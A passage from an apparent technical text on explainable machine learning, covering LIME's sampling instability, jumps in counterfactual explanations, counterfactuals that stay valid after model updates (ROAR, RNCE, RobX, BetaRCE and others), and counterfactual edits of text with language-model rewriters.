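Drawing more copies does not always make one feature's lead clear. Near applicant A, income and debt affect the toy lender's score equally. If both also vary equally among the copies, an explanation limited to one feature will name income in about half of runs and debt in the rest, however many copies LIME draws. Zhou and colleagues set an upper limit on the number of copies for such cases. Telling the user that the two features are tied would be more informative.

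Extra copies also take time, because the model has to run on each one. *BayLIME* points out that this may be impractical where users need a quick answer. *Green LIME* tries to get more information from fewer copies by using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that plans measurements to make estimates as precise as possible. With one feature, the best plan is to place the copies near two points, at equal distances on either side of the instance.

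*Green LIME* tests the plan on a curve with one feature, explaining 11 instances 100 times each with ten copies per run. The planned copies gave a smaller average error at ten of the 11 instances. For the instance in the middle of the range, the average correlation between the surrogate and the model was 0.96 with planned copies and 0.39 with LIME's random ones. With a single feature, all rising lines have the same correlation with the model, and falling lines have that correlation with the sign reversed. An average of 0.39 therefore means that about 30% of LIME's lines sloped in the wrong direction, assuming the planned copies always gave the right one. By the same calculation, between 2% and 13% of the lines sloped the wrong way at five other instances. People normally use far more than ten copies, so these percentages are not typical, but they show how often a small random sample can get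 the direction wrong. The plan also assumes that somebody has already found a suitable width.

Another approach, DLIME, uses no random copies. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), it groups the training cases into clusters and fits the surrogate to real cases near the instance, so every run gives the same result. But Visani and colleagues warn that such a surrogate may approximate the model badly where there are few training cases. Fixing LIME's random seed also makes every run identical, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate.

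### Where a counterfactual search starts

Searches for the smallest change have a similar problem if they start from random points. In the earlier example, a search for applicant A that began at savings of 24 stopped just below 25 and missed the closer change in income. Suppose that 40% of starting points lead to the income change and 60% to the savings change. Two people who each ran a single search would get different answers 48% of the time. If each ran ten searches and kept the closest result, each would have only a 0.6% chance of missing the income change.

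Restarting the search doesn't resolve ties. Under plain L1 distance, the change to A's income, the change to A's debt and mixtures of the two still tie, so the search returns whichever it reaches first. Always starting from A's own data makes the answer repeatable, but that answer could be a distant counterfactual. Choosing the sparsest of the tied changes rules out the mixtures, although income and debt would still tie.

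### Similar cases, different explanations

Even with fixed settings and no randomness, an explanation can still change sharply between two nearly identical cases. Robustness to the input means that the explanation φ(x) is continuous in x, so φ(z) approaches φ(x) as z approaches x. The usual argument for this requirement is that similar people should get similar advice.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show with a simple model that the smallest change can fail it. The model has two features and the score

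f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1

where ‖x‖ is the straight-line distance from the origin. Scores of zero or more bring approval, so the model rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1. For a rejected applicant, the closest way out is directly away from the centre:

φ(x) = x/‖x‖ − x

The smallest change that alters the prediction is +0.99 along the first feature for an applicant at (0.01, 0), and −0.99 for an applicant at (−0.01, 0). The two applicants are 0.02 apart, but their explanations point in opposite directions. At the exact centre, every point on the circle is equally close. Choosing one of them doesn't make the explanation continuous, because the explanation approaches a different limit depending on the direction from which applicants approach the centre.

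The toy lender's explanations can jump too. With each change divided by its feature's spread, raising A's income by 4 has a distance of 0.40, the same as raising savings from 20.2 to 25. An applicant like A but with savings of 20.1 would therefore hear that she needs 4 more in income. With savings of 20.3, she would hear only that she needs 4.7 more in savings.

A small change in the input can abruptly change the advice, but it changes the distance to the closest counterfactual only slightly. If one applicant needs to move by 0.40 to get approved, another applicant 0.02 away can move to the first applicant's position and then make the same change, so she needs to move by at most 0.42.

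In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) measured how much other kinds of explanation change when the input changes slightly. They used 32 datasets and three types of model, made 20 slightly altered copies of each case, and compared the explanations. A score of 0 means no change, and scores have no upper limit. For cases that all three models classified correctly, grouped by model accuracy, the groups' average scores were between 0.12 and 0.45 for LIME and between about 1.0 and 1.4 for Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from sampled inputs.

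LIME's apparent advantage may mean little. On a scale from −1 to 1, LIME's faithfulness to the model averaged between −0.08 and 0.28 in the same groups, while Kernel SHAP's averaged between 0.28 and 0.57. Pereira and colleagues ran LIME with a kernel width of 0.1 and ridge regression, which together can shrink its coefficients almost to zero, and coefficients that are always close to zero don't change much. Kernel SHAP used only 200 random samples for data with 93 features on average, so part of its variation may have come from the sampling rather than the input.

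Averages can also hide extreme cases. Pereira and colleagues tested feature ablation, too. This method replaces one feature at a time with that feature's average and records how much the output changes. Its average scores were usually below 0.7, but one result was 72.6 when they recorded the largest change among the altered copies instead of the average.

### Why no method can avoid every jump

Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some models no explanation can be both robust to small changes in the input and useful for recourse. Their result covers any explanation that gives each feature a number, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It also covers counterfactual explanations, where each feature's number is its change from x to x′.

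Their definition of usefulness requires little of φ(x). Each person has a reach δ, the furthest she can move from x. If some input within reach would satisfy her, φ(x) must point towards such an input, though not necessarily the closest one, and its length doesn't matter. If no input within reach would satisfy her, φ(x) can be anything. They call this property recourse sensitivity, and an explanation that points to the closest counterfactual always has it.

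The conflict already appears with one feature and the score f(x) = x². Suppose that everyone wants to raise their score by at least 1 and can move by at most 2. Moving left by 2 changes the score by

(x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x

which is at least 1 if x is at most 0.75. Shorter moves to the left don't help anyone with a higher x. By symmetry, moving right works if x is at least −0.75.

| Position of x | Direction that works | What φ(x) must be |
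|---|---|---|
| Below −0.75 | Left only | Negative |
| From −0.75 to 0.75 | Left or right | Negative or positive, but not zero |
| Above 0.75 | Right only | Positive |

A continuous φ that is negative on the left and positive on the right must equal zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. But φ can't be zero in that range, because moving in either direction would work there. So no φ can be both continuous and recourse sensitive for this model. Even an explanation that switches quickly but smoothly from left to right would fail, because at some point it would give no direction.

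The theorem extends this argument to other goals. It makes four assumptions:

- The person's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
- There is some output that would not satisfy her if she stayed where she was, and another that would satisfy her if she moved to it.
- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than her reach, along which she is free to move.
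- She can change all of her features, or at most a fixed number of them, or can move only in certain directions.

Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which the two properties cannot both hold. Fokkema and colleagues construct one whose output is unsatisfactory in the middle of the line and satisfactory towards both ends. People near one end can reach only that end, while those in the middle can reach either, so the table's argument applies again. For models with many features, Fokkema and colleagues make the output depend on only one feature.

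Fokkema and colleagues expect this conflict in most models that people use in practice, including decision trees and neural networks, although the theorem doesn't mean that every model has it. They expect it to be common because the argument needs only two overlapping groups of people, one that can succeed by moving left and one by moving right, with neither group containing the other.

Methods that are always continuous must therefore sometimes fail to provide recourse. SmoothGrad's averaged slope is 2x for the quadratic model. At x = 0 the slope is zero, although the person could succeed by moving in either direction. At x = 0.01 it is 0.02, which has the right sign, but a reader could easily conclude that the feature hardly matters.

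Fokkema and colleagues also give a more practical example, inspired by one author's failed attempts to upload a photograph for a Dutch railway card. Their model accepts a portrait if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background is large enough. When the two are equally bright, making the background darker or lighter would help. For one such picture, the gradient methods and LIME with its automatic patches gave every pixel a value of zero. SHAP gave every pixel a slightly negative value, and LIME with one patch for the person and one for the background gave every pixel a large positive value. Brightening or darkening the whole picture equally doesn't change the contrast, so none of these explanations would have helped.

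### When both properties are possible

Some models avoid the conflict. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the smallest change is both continuous and recourse sensitive under three conditions. The model's score must be continuous, people must be free to change any feature, and the set of approved inputs must be convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In that case every rejected input has exactly one closest approved input by straight-line distance, so there are no ties. The change is

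φ(x) = P(x) − x

where P(x) is the closest approved input, and P(x) moves gradually as x moves.

Linear models meet this condition, since their approved inputs lie on one side of a flat boundary. The toy lender doesn't, because it can reject an applicant halfway between two it approves. It approves an applicant whose income minus debt is 30 and who has no savings, and another whose income minus debt is 0 and who has savings of 25, but it rejects the applicant halfway between them, at 15 and 12.5. If the lender required both of its approval criteria instead of either one, the approved set would be convex and the smallest change would never jump. Whether the condition holds also depends on which outcome the person wants. In the circle example, the inputs outside the circle don't form a convex set, but the circle and its interior do, so the explanation would never jump for a person outside who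 wanted to get in.

Fokkema and colleagues consider several options for models without this property, one of which is to accept jumps as rare exceptions. For the closest counterfactual of a classifier, the inputs with ties take up no volume, like the single point at the centre of the circle. Many people can still be affected, because everyone close to a tie has a near neighbour with a very different explanation. If a model approved only narrow bands of income at 30, 31, 32 and so on, every applicant between two bands would be within about 0.5 of a jump.

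Another option is to use only very simple models, but they consider this unworkable because adding a single quadratic feature can bring the problem back. A third is to explain the prediction with more abstract features. The photographer could be told to increase the contrast, which is correct advice on both sides of the tie. This works when people know how to act on the abstract feature. In the quadratic example, someone at x = 1 who is told to increase x² would not learn from that advice that moving right is the only change within her reach.

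The most promising option is to give a set of explanations instead of one. In the quadratic example, people below −0.75 would be told "left", people above 0.75 would be told "right", and those in between would be told both. The set still changes suddenly at −0.75 and 0.75, where it gains or loses a direction, but nobody's advice reverses. In the toy lender example, the applicant with savings of 20.1 would be told that she needs 4 more in income, 4 less in debt, or 4.9 more in savings. With savings of 20.3, only the last number would change, to 4.7. Robustness is therefore another reason to offer several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommended, although doing so makes the explanation longer.

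### Whether a jump is a fault

If LIME gives two different explanations of the same prediction because its random copies differed, the difference is a fault of the method and reflects nothing about the model. Two explanations that differ because of the kernel width may each correctly describe a different neighbourhood, but a user who isn't told the widths will think they conflict.

When a counterfactual jumps near a tie, by contrast, both explanations are true. The applicant with savings of 20.1 is slightly closer to approval through her income, and the one with 20.3 is slightly closer through her savings. The explanations still mislead them, because each applicant hears about only one option when the other would work almost as well. This can matter in practice, since an extra 4 in income might take one of them years, while the other could add 4.7 to her savings by selling her car. Fokkema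 and colleagues argue that when recourse and robustness conflict, recourse should come first. This seems right for someone who wants a different decision, because a robust explanation that gives her no direction is useless to her.

A jump in the explanation can also reveal a flaw in the model. Suppose a lender's model approves incomes of 42 or more but, through an accident of training, also approves those between 39.0 and 39.2. The smallest change that would get an applicant approved is earning 1.3 more if she earns 40.7, but earning 1.3 less if she earns 40.5. Earning less is absurd advice, but the explanation describes the model accurately. A straight line fitted to all incomes from 36 to 46 would change very little between the two applicants and would hide the flaw from them and the lender.

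Stability therefore can't replace checking an explanation against the model. Fokkema and colleagues also cite research showing that people can deliberately build models whose explanations are misleading. An applicant near a point where the explanation jumps can easily check hers by applying her neighbour's suggested change to her own case and running the model. If that change alters her prediction too, the two explanations describe alternatives that were open to both of them.

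## When a small change in the model overturns the explanation

Applicant A may need a year to raise her income from 38 to 42. If the lender retrains its model in the meantime and the new rule requires income minus debt to be at least 30.5 instead of 30, the lender will reject her again even though she made the recommended change. An income of 43 would have been enough under both rules.

The advice is fragile because the search made the change as small as possible. When the score varies continuously, the closest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, since any point beyond it would leave room for a smaller change. Any update that lowers the score at that point makes the counterfactual invalid. If updates are equally likely to raise and to lower the score there, half of all closest counterfactuals will fail, however small the updates are. A's original rejection is much more stable, since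 her score of −4 is well below zero.

A counterfactual is robust to a change in the model if it stays valid afterwards. Robustness differs from continuity in the input, which concerns similar applicants who face the same model.

### The margin that makes a change safe

How far A should go past the boundary depends on how much the model might change. Take a linear score w·x + b, and suppose that an update can move b and each weight by at most ε in either direction. Moving a weight by ε changes the score by ε times the size of the feature value it multiplies. The worst update lowers the score by all of these amounts at once, and by another ε through b, so x′ stays valid under every such update exactly when

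w·x′ + b ≥ ε(‖x′‖₁ + 1)

where ‖x′‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the feature values. For the rule that income minus debt must be at least 30, with A's debt of 12 and ε = 0.01, her new income i has to satisfy

i − 42 ≥ 0.01(i + 12 + 1)

which gives an income of about 42.56. The worst update turns the score into 0.99 × income − 1.01 × debt − 30.01, and at 42.56 this is just zero. A therefore has to raise her income by 4.56 instead of 4.

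An input may have to change much more if the new prediction must survive small changes in the model. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the score x₂ − x₁ and the input (0.7, 0.5). Raising x₂ by 0.2 is enough to change the original model's prediction. If each weight can move by up to 0.1, x₂ has to rise by about 0.36 to ensure the prediction still changes.

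Limiting how far the parameters can move is an awkward way to define a small change, because the limit's effect depends on how the developer records the features. Suppose the lender stores income as the difference from an average of 35, and debt as the difference from an average of 10. The rule becomes income − debt − 5 ≥ 0 and gives every applicant the same decision as before. But A's feature values are now much smaller, so with the same ε of 0.01 she needs an income of only 42.10. If the lender keeps the old units and the update can also give a weight to her savings, she needs 42.66. Someone has to decide which changes to the model count as small, just as they have to choose a distance function for changes to the input.

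### Equally accurate models

Explanations can also differ between comparable models that a lender could have deployed on the same day. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or predictive multiplicity when the models give the same input conflicting labels.

Suppose the lender trains two models on the same 1,000 past applicants, and each gets 950 of them right. One approves incomes of at least 42, and the other approves savings of at least 14. The lender has no reason to prefer either on accuracy. It would tell A that she needs 4 more in income if it used the first model and 4 more in savings if it used the second, and neither change would help her under the other model. The models disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so switching between them would change at most 100 of the 1,000 decisions, even though it would completely change A's explanation.

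Neural networks can differ in this way because training starts from random numbers. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) retrained networks on the same data with a different random seed. This changed an average of 4.57% of test predictions across four datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, however, half of the counterfactuals generated with Wachter and colleagues' 2017 objective failed under a new seed. These counterfactuals gather near the decision boundary, where the networks are most likely to disagree, while ordinary cases are spread over the whole input space.

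Such a counterfactual is still true of the lender's deployed model, but part of the reason the lender rejected an applicant may be the random seed.

Local surrogates change with the model too, but usually more gradually. If the altered copies and the selected features stay fixed, each coefficient is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, so a slight change in the outputs changes it only slightly. A narrower neighbourhood allows a larger change. With one feature and two copies at a distance h on either side of the instance, a change of at most η in each output moves the slope by at most η/h. An update that moves scores by up to 0.5 can change the slope by 0.05 when h is 10, and by 1 when h is 0.5, which could erase the whole effect of A's income from the narrower explanation.

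### Guarding against shifts in the parameters

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse), which they believe was the first method for finding recourse that survives a change in the model. It searches for a change that works even under the worst permitted shift δ in the parameters:

min over x′, max over δ:  loss of the shifted model at x′ + λ·d(x, x′)

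The loss is small when the shifted model gives the desired class. The method finds the shift that most increases the loss for the current x′, moves x′ one step to reduce that loss, and repeats until the result converges. For a nonlinear model, it first fits a LIME surrogate near the instance and then applies the same procedure to shifts in the surrogate's weights, so any error in the surrogate carries over to the result.

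Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on model updates caused by real differences in data. They generated advice from a model trained on one version of a dataset, then checked it on a model trained on another version. The table gives their results for logistic regression with L1 distance. "Ordinary" refers to the 2017 objective.

| What differed in the new data | Ordinary: still valid | ROAR: still valid | Ordinary: distance | ROAR: distance |
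|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected coding errors (German credit) | 54% | 94% | 1.02 | 3.13 |
| Another period (Californian small-business loans) | 31% | 98% | 3.57 | 3.14 |
| Another school (Portuguese students) | 29% | 67% | 8.37 | 10.88 |

ROAR's lower distance on the business loans means that the ordinary search missed closer counterfactuals. A third method, based on integer programming, found closer ones, at an average distance of 1.50, but only 16% of them survived the change in the model. A survival rate so far below half suggests that the boundary moved against most of these applicants rather than in random directions.

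ROAR's gradient search may also miss the best solution to its optimization problem. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) uses the same formulation and compares new algorithms with ROAR. *RoCourseNet* (2022) looks for the worst shift in the training data rather than in the model's parameters. It also trains the predictive model and the recourse together, which only the model's builder can do.

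To guarantee that x′ remains valid, Jiang and colleagues replace every parameter with an interval. If each parameter can shift by at most 0.05, for example, a weight of 0.8 becomes the range from 0.75 to 0.85. A solver then computes a lower bound on the output for x′ over all models in these ranges. If the bound is above the threshold, no permitted shift can invalidate x′. For a linear model, this test is equivalent to the margin formula.

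Their method, RNCE (Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations), searches the training data for the case closest to x that passes the test. It can then move from that case back towards x in small steps, as long as each new point also passes. It always finds an answer if at least one training case in the desired class passes.

The test is practical for small networks, like those Jiang and colleagues used, with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons, but less so for larger ones. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that deciding whether some permitted shift invalidates a counterfactual is NP-complete. No known exact method therefore stays fast for every large network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

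Marzari and colleagues therefore draw random shifts and check whether x′ stays valid under each one. Their method, APΔS, gives guarantees such as "with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of permitted shifts leave this counterfactual valid". That guarantee takes 1,378 random shifts, because a counterfactual that fails under 0.5% of shifts would stay valid in all of them only about once in a thousand attempts.

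This weaker guarantee requires a much smaller margin when a model has many parameters. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features, all equal to 1 for some applicant, and ε is 0.01. By the margin formula, the score must be at least 10.01 to withstand the worst shift, in which every parameter moves in the direction that lowers it. In a random shift most of the movements cancel, and a score of about 0.47 is enough to withstand 99.5% of them. Random shifts may be the more realistic assumption, since an ordinary update isn't chosen to overturn the explanation, but they are still not the same as retraining.

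### Guarding against changes in the decisions

Other methods make assumptions about the model's outputs or about how the lender will retrain it. RBR (Robust Bayesian Recourse) samples points near the boundary and represents each class there as a mixture of bell curves. It then searches for an x′ that would still resemble the approved class if those mixtures shifted by a limited amount.

RobX examines only the current model, at inputs close to x′. It draws a random cloud of points around x′ and computes

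stability = average probability of the desired class − standard deviation of that probability

If the stability is too low, the method moves x′ towards a stable training case in the desired class. For applicant A, suppose the cloud of points around x′ has a spread of 1 in both income and debt, and each approval counts as a probability of 1 and each rejection as 0. At an income of 42, half of the cloud is approved, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 and the stability is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The stability rises to 0.65 at an income of 44 and 0.95 at 46.

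RobX relies on the assumption that points deep inside the region that today's model approves will stay approved after retraining. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, object that RobX depends heavily on the model's probabilities being accurate, and that users have to tune its threshold for each dataset.

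BetaRCE tests counterfactuals on models that the lender might really train. The lender lists the changes it expects, such as new data, another random seed or different training settings, and trains a sample of models that differ in these ways. The method starts from any ordinary counterfactual and moves it until enough of the sampled models approve it, with a threshold that accounts for the small sample. With 32 models, the lender might demand 95% confidence that at least 90% of all such models would approve the counterfactual x′. If all 32 approve it, the lower bound on the share is 94% and x′ passes. If one rejects it, the bound falls to 88% and x′ fails. The lender can train the 32 models once and use them for every applicant, but the guarantee covers only the changes it listed.

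Two methods from 2026 also use many models. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, start from a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed value for each. They search for an x′ whose probability of the desired class is high on average and varies little across the distribution. After an update,

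new probability ≥ old probability − 2·√(KL/2)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution over the parameters has moved. A counterfactual with a probability of 0.95 is certain to stay above 0.5 if KL is at most 0.101. (The factor 2 is unnecessary for a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. Without it, the limit would be about 0.405.)

In Duell and Fan's tabulated example, KL divergence stayed below 0.0005, but each update added only 1% of the data and adjusted only the network's last layer, at a very low learning rate. They acknowledge that the bound means little unless updates are this small. Once KL divergence reaches 0.5, the bound allows any probability.

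Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, train 40 models on random resamples of the data and average their probabilities at each training case. A generative model then learns what cases look like at each level of this average. Their method, CROCE, uses the generative model to find a plausible x′ where the average should be at least γ, a threshold the user chooses. On home-equity credit data, increasing γ from 0.7 to 0.9 raised the share of retrained neural networks that accepted the counterfactuals from 92.9% to 97.7%, but also raised the average L1 distance from 2.2 to 3.2.

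They also describe γ as the minimum fraction of models that should agree, which isn't quite right. An average of 0.7 could come from 40 models that all give 0.7 and so approve, or from 17 that give 1 and 23 that give slightly less than 0.5 and so reject.

### Every method against the same changes

Each method has usually done well in its own tests, but those tests changed the model in different ways. Kostrzewa and Zięba compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones under a single protocol. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, which covered breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit. For each network, they built 25 altered versions for each of eight kinds of change, making 1,000 altered models per dataset. Each method produced its counterfactuals from the original network, without access to the altered versions.

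| Kind of change | How they made it | Test predictions altered |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap retraining | Random resample of the training cases | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Different width or depth | 4.69% |
| New initialization | Different random seed | 4.57% |
| Labels | 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels flipped | 3.69% |
| Training settings | Different optimiser, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10% |
| Added data | Up to a fifth more training cases | 2.18% |
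| Deleted data | 1%, 5% or 10% of the cases removed | 1.87% |
| Bounded parameter shifts | Each parameter moved by at most 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95% |

The bounded shifts that RNCE and APΔS guard against alter the fewest predictions. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals remained valid under these shifts, but only 11% did under a new initialization and 16% under a new architecture. With the 2017 objective, 50% remained valid under a new initialization. Its counterfactuals also remained valid under 96% of the bounded shifts, even though it has no protection against them, probably because its search ended slightly past the decision boundary.

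The next table gives the share of valid counterfactuals that survived, averaged over all eight kinds of change. The number in brackets is the average distance per feature, with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation.

| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine | Home-equity credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 objective | 68% (1.16) | 59% (0.45) | 60% (0.31) | 52% (0.44) |
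| Nearest approved training case | 95% (1.55) | 86% (1.20) | 82% (0.72) | 83% (0.86) |
| APΔS | 59% (0.69) | 84% (0.28) | 96% (0.24) | 95% (0.36) |
| RBR | 77% (1.10) | 82% (0.54) | 77% (0.33) | 67% (0.49) |
| ROAR with LIME | 95% (1.23) | 93% (1.31) | 93% (0.41) | 93% (0.48) |
| BetaRCE | 97% (1.86) | 99% (1.13) | 97% (0.53) | 98% (0.92) |
| RNCE | 99% (1.57) | 98% (1.34) | 99% (0.86) | 99% (0.95) |
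| RobX, balanced | 99.9% (1.92) | 100% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100% (0.96) |
| RobX, robust-first | 100% (2.62) | 100% (2.32) | 100% (1.30) | 100% (1.37) |

RobX's robustness never fell below 99.4% for any dataset or kind of model change. Its robust-first setting needed the largest changes to the input on every dataset, roughly two to five times the distance of the 2017 objective. The balanced setting was almost as robust with much smaller changes, so most of the extra distance added little robustness. Of the three most robust methods, BetaRCE needed the smallest changes on every dataset except breast cancer.

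Survival rates can overstate how well a method works if it often fails to produce valid advice in the first place. On the wine data, only 73% of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid for the original network. Counting these failures, ROAR gave advice that stayed valid after the model changed in 68% of cases, which was worse than returning the nearest approved training case. APΔS ran out of time on nearly 10% of the breast cancer cases.

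RNCE's counterfactuals mostly survived retraining, although its certificate doesn't cover retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to the way they retrained the networks and warn that other kinds of retraining could invalidate many of them. Raising the limit on parameter changes until it covers retraining doesn't work. Swapping two neurons with their connections reorders the parameters without changing any predictions, so two networks can make nearly the same decisions with very different parameters. When Kostrzewa and Zięba set APΔS's limit from networks trained with different seeds, it rose from under 0.01 to between 0.6 and 1.0 on the breast cancer and diabetes data. With these limits, APΔS found no counterfactuals in a small trial on the same data.

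RobX's near-perfect results also depend on its settings. Kostrzewa and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression for home-equity credit. When they used the lowest stability threshold that still gave a valid counterfactual for every validation case, only 43% of the counterfactuals remained valid after retraining. With the highest such threshold, essentially all of them did, but their L1 distance was 3.6 times as large.

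None of the benchmark's eight changes involves a different population, such as applicants during a recession. The business loans in ROAR's tests came from different periods, and only 31% of ordinary counterfactuals for those loans remained valid. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about routine retraining, but a lender that expects its applicants to change should test its advice on data from different periods.

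### Honouring the advice instead

All of these methods make the applicant do more. If half of the closest counterfactuals would have remained valid after the model changed, half of the applicants who make the larger change do so unnecessarily. The lender could instead bear the risk itself. Upadhyay and colleagues consider it critical that a lender can approve anyone who fully follows its advice. Jiang and colleagues warn that a mortgage provider may be liable if it rejects an applicant who has made the changes it recommended.

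The toy lender could promise A that, for the next twelve months, it will approve her if her income is at least 42, her debt at most 12 and her savings at least 10. This promise would work much like a price quotation. When she reapplies, the lender only needs to check these three conditions, whatever its new model predicts. She has to raise her income by 4, not 4.56, and she learns that her debt must not rise.

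Keeping a promise to approve A costs the lender little when the model changes little. Under the new threshold of 30.5, A falls short by 0.5, so the new model rates her only slightly below someone it would approve. After a recession, the promise might force the lender to approve many people who are unlikely to repay, so the lender would want it to have an expiry date. But the robust methods also assume limited changes, so they would not protect A much after a recession. The promise can also seem unfair to a new applicant who has the same finances as A but would be rejected under the new rule.

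The lender could also treat the two alike by freezing the model until every promise expires. But then everyone would get decisions from an outdated model, and the lender couldn't correct faults it had already found, such as the coding errors in the German credit data. Keeping the old conditions only for people who hold a promise seems clearly better.

Ferrario and Loi propose adding the issued counterfactuals to the training data so that the new model learns to produce the outcomes they describe. Kostrzewa and colleagues object that this requires changing how the model is trained, which is impossible when another company manages the model. Stępka and colleagues add that it may make the model less accurate. The method also trains the model to approve people like A with an income of 42 before anyone knows whether such people repay.

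An institution can promise an outcome only if it controls that outcome. A hospital can't promise a patient that her risk of diabetes will be low once she reaches a certain weight, so a margin is the only protection in that case. A margin also helps people who narrowly miss their target. If A aims for 42.56 and reaches 42.3, the original model would still approve her, whereas a promise that starts at 42 doesn't cover someone who reaches 41.9. The lender could offer her both, by guaranteeing approval at 42 for a year and telling her which higher income nearly all of its retrained models would accept.

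## Minimal changes in text, and language models that explain their own decisions

Three numbers describe Applicant A, so a change of 4 in her income is easy to measure. A film review has no ready-made list of features, so to find the smallest change that would make a classifier label a negative review positive, we first have to decide what counts as a feature, how to measure the distance between two texts, and which altered texts still make sense.

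### What counts as a small edit

The features of a text could be letters, words, phrases, or ideas such as a complaint about the acting. Most methods use words or tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) measures distance by the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, turn a distance of this kind into a score between 0 and 1:

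closeness = 1 − number of edits / length of the longer text

If we count whole words, "The film was good" and "The film was not good" have a closeness of 0.8, although they have opposite meanings. "I enjoyed the film" and "The film pleased me" have a closeness of 0, although they mean nearly the same thing.

The usual alternative is semantic similarity. An encoder, itself a neural network, converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This handles paraphrases better, but the distance function is now another model that nobody can interpret. It also penalises the change the user asked for, because a review has to change its meaning to go from negative to positive.

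Guaranteeing that an edit is the smallest possible is rarely practical. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a sentence of 20 words has about 200,000 versions that differ in one word and about 19 billion that differ in two, most of them nonsense. Martens and Provost allowed only deletions, which reduces the number of versions to about a million. But deletions can't show that replacing "dull" with "brilliant" would have changed the prediction.

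### Rewriting until the prediction changes

One way to get readable edits is to mask a few words that matter to the prediction and have a language model fill the gaps with words that suit the desired class. If the prediction stays the same, the method masks more words and tries again. The results usually read naturally, but the method can change only the masked parts of the text.

A second language model can also rewrite the text freely. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), this model writes an altered text, and the classifier being explained is then run on it. If the prediction hasn't changed, the rewriting model gets feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words from LIME or a similar method, or the rewriting model's written criticism of its own attempt. The loop stops as soon as the prediction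 changes, because further rounds can undo a valid counterfactual.

Wang and colleagues score the edits in three ways. The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted class changes. Semantic similarity measures how close the edited text stays to the original in meaning. Perplexity, a measure of fluency, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model, here GPT-2, gives each token. A perplexity of 40 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) considers GPT-2 perplexity unsuitable for other languages because the model was trained only on English text.

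The table compares iFlip with three other methods. FIZLE prompts the rewriting model for a minimal edit. CGG also gives the model the quarter of the words that matter most. Causal What-Ifs has the model revise its own drafts without outside feedback. Llama 3.3 70B did the rewriting, and the classifier being explained was BERT, a much smaller and older model.

| Method | Film reviews: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity | News topics: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
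|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92% | 0.87 | 35 | 42% | 0.71 | 57 |
| CGG | 89% | 0.87 | 53 | 53% | 0.69 | 122 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92% | 0.79 | 32 | 64% | 0.46 | 44 |
| iFlip, written criticism | 99.6% | 0.90 | 37 | 90% | 0.53 | 64 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 100% | 0.90 | 34 | 98% | 0.46 | 66 |

Film reviews are easy to flip because a few words express the verdict. The topic of a news article runs through the whole text, so turning a sports story into a business story takes a heavy rewrite. At a similarity of 0.46, the result is a valid counterfactual but hardly a minimal one, and a reader would struggle to tell which words changed the prediction. Part of iFlip's lead over FIZLE and CGG probably comes from its extra attempts, since the other two methods produce only one version. Wang and colleagues also report that people preferred iFlip's edits, but only three people took part,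 and they rated ten articles.

### Deleted words as a neighbourhood

Local surrogates have a related problem with text. On average, LIME's altered copies lose about half their words. "I did not find a single scene in this film boring" might become "I did find scene film boring". A classifier trained on complete reviews may give unreliable outputs for fragments like this, and the weight that LIME gives "not" depends largely on those outputs.

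Narrowing the kernel doesn't solve this. An income can change by any small amount, but this sentence has only 11 copies with one word missing, and several of them are already ungrammatical. Filling the gaps with a language model would give natural sentences, but the weight for "not" would depend on whether the language model replaced it with "never" or "really". The problem may be less serious for classifiers trained on headlines, search queries or text messages, where missing words are normal.

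### Computed and written explanations

A user of a large language model (LLM) can ask it what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. If asked what would have changed this prediction, the model might write that it would have predicted a low risk if his blood pressure had been 110.

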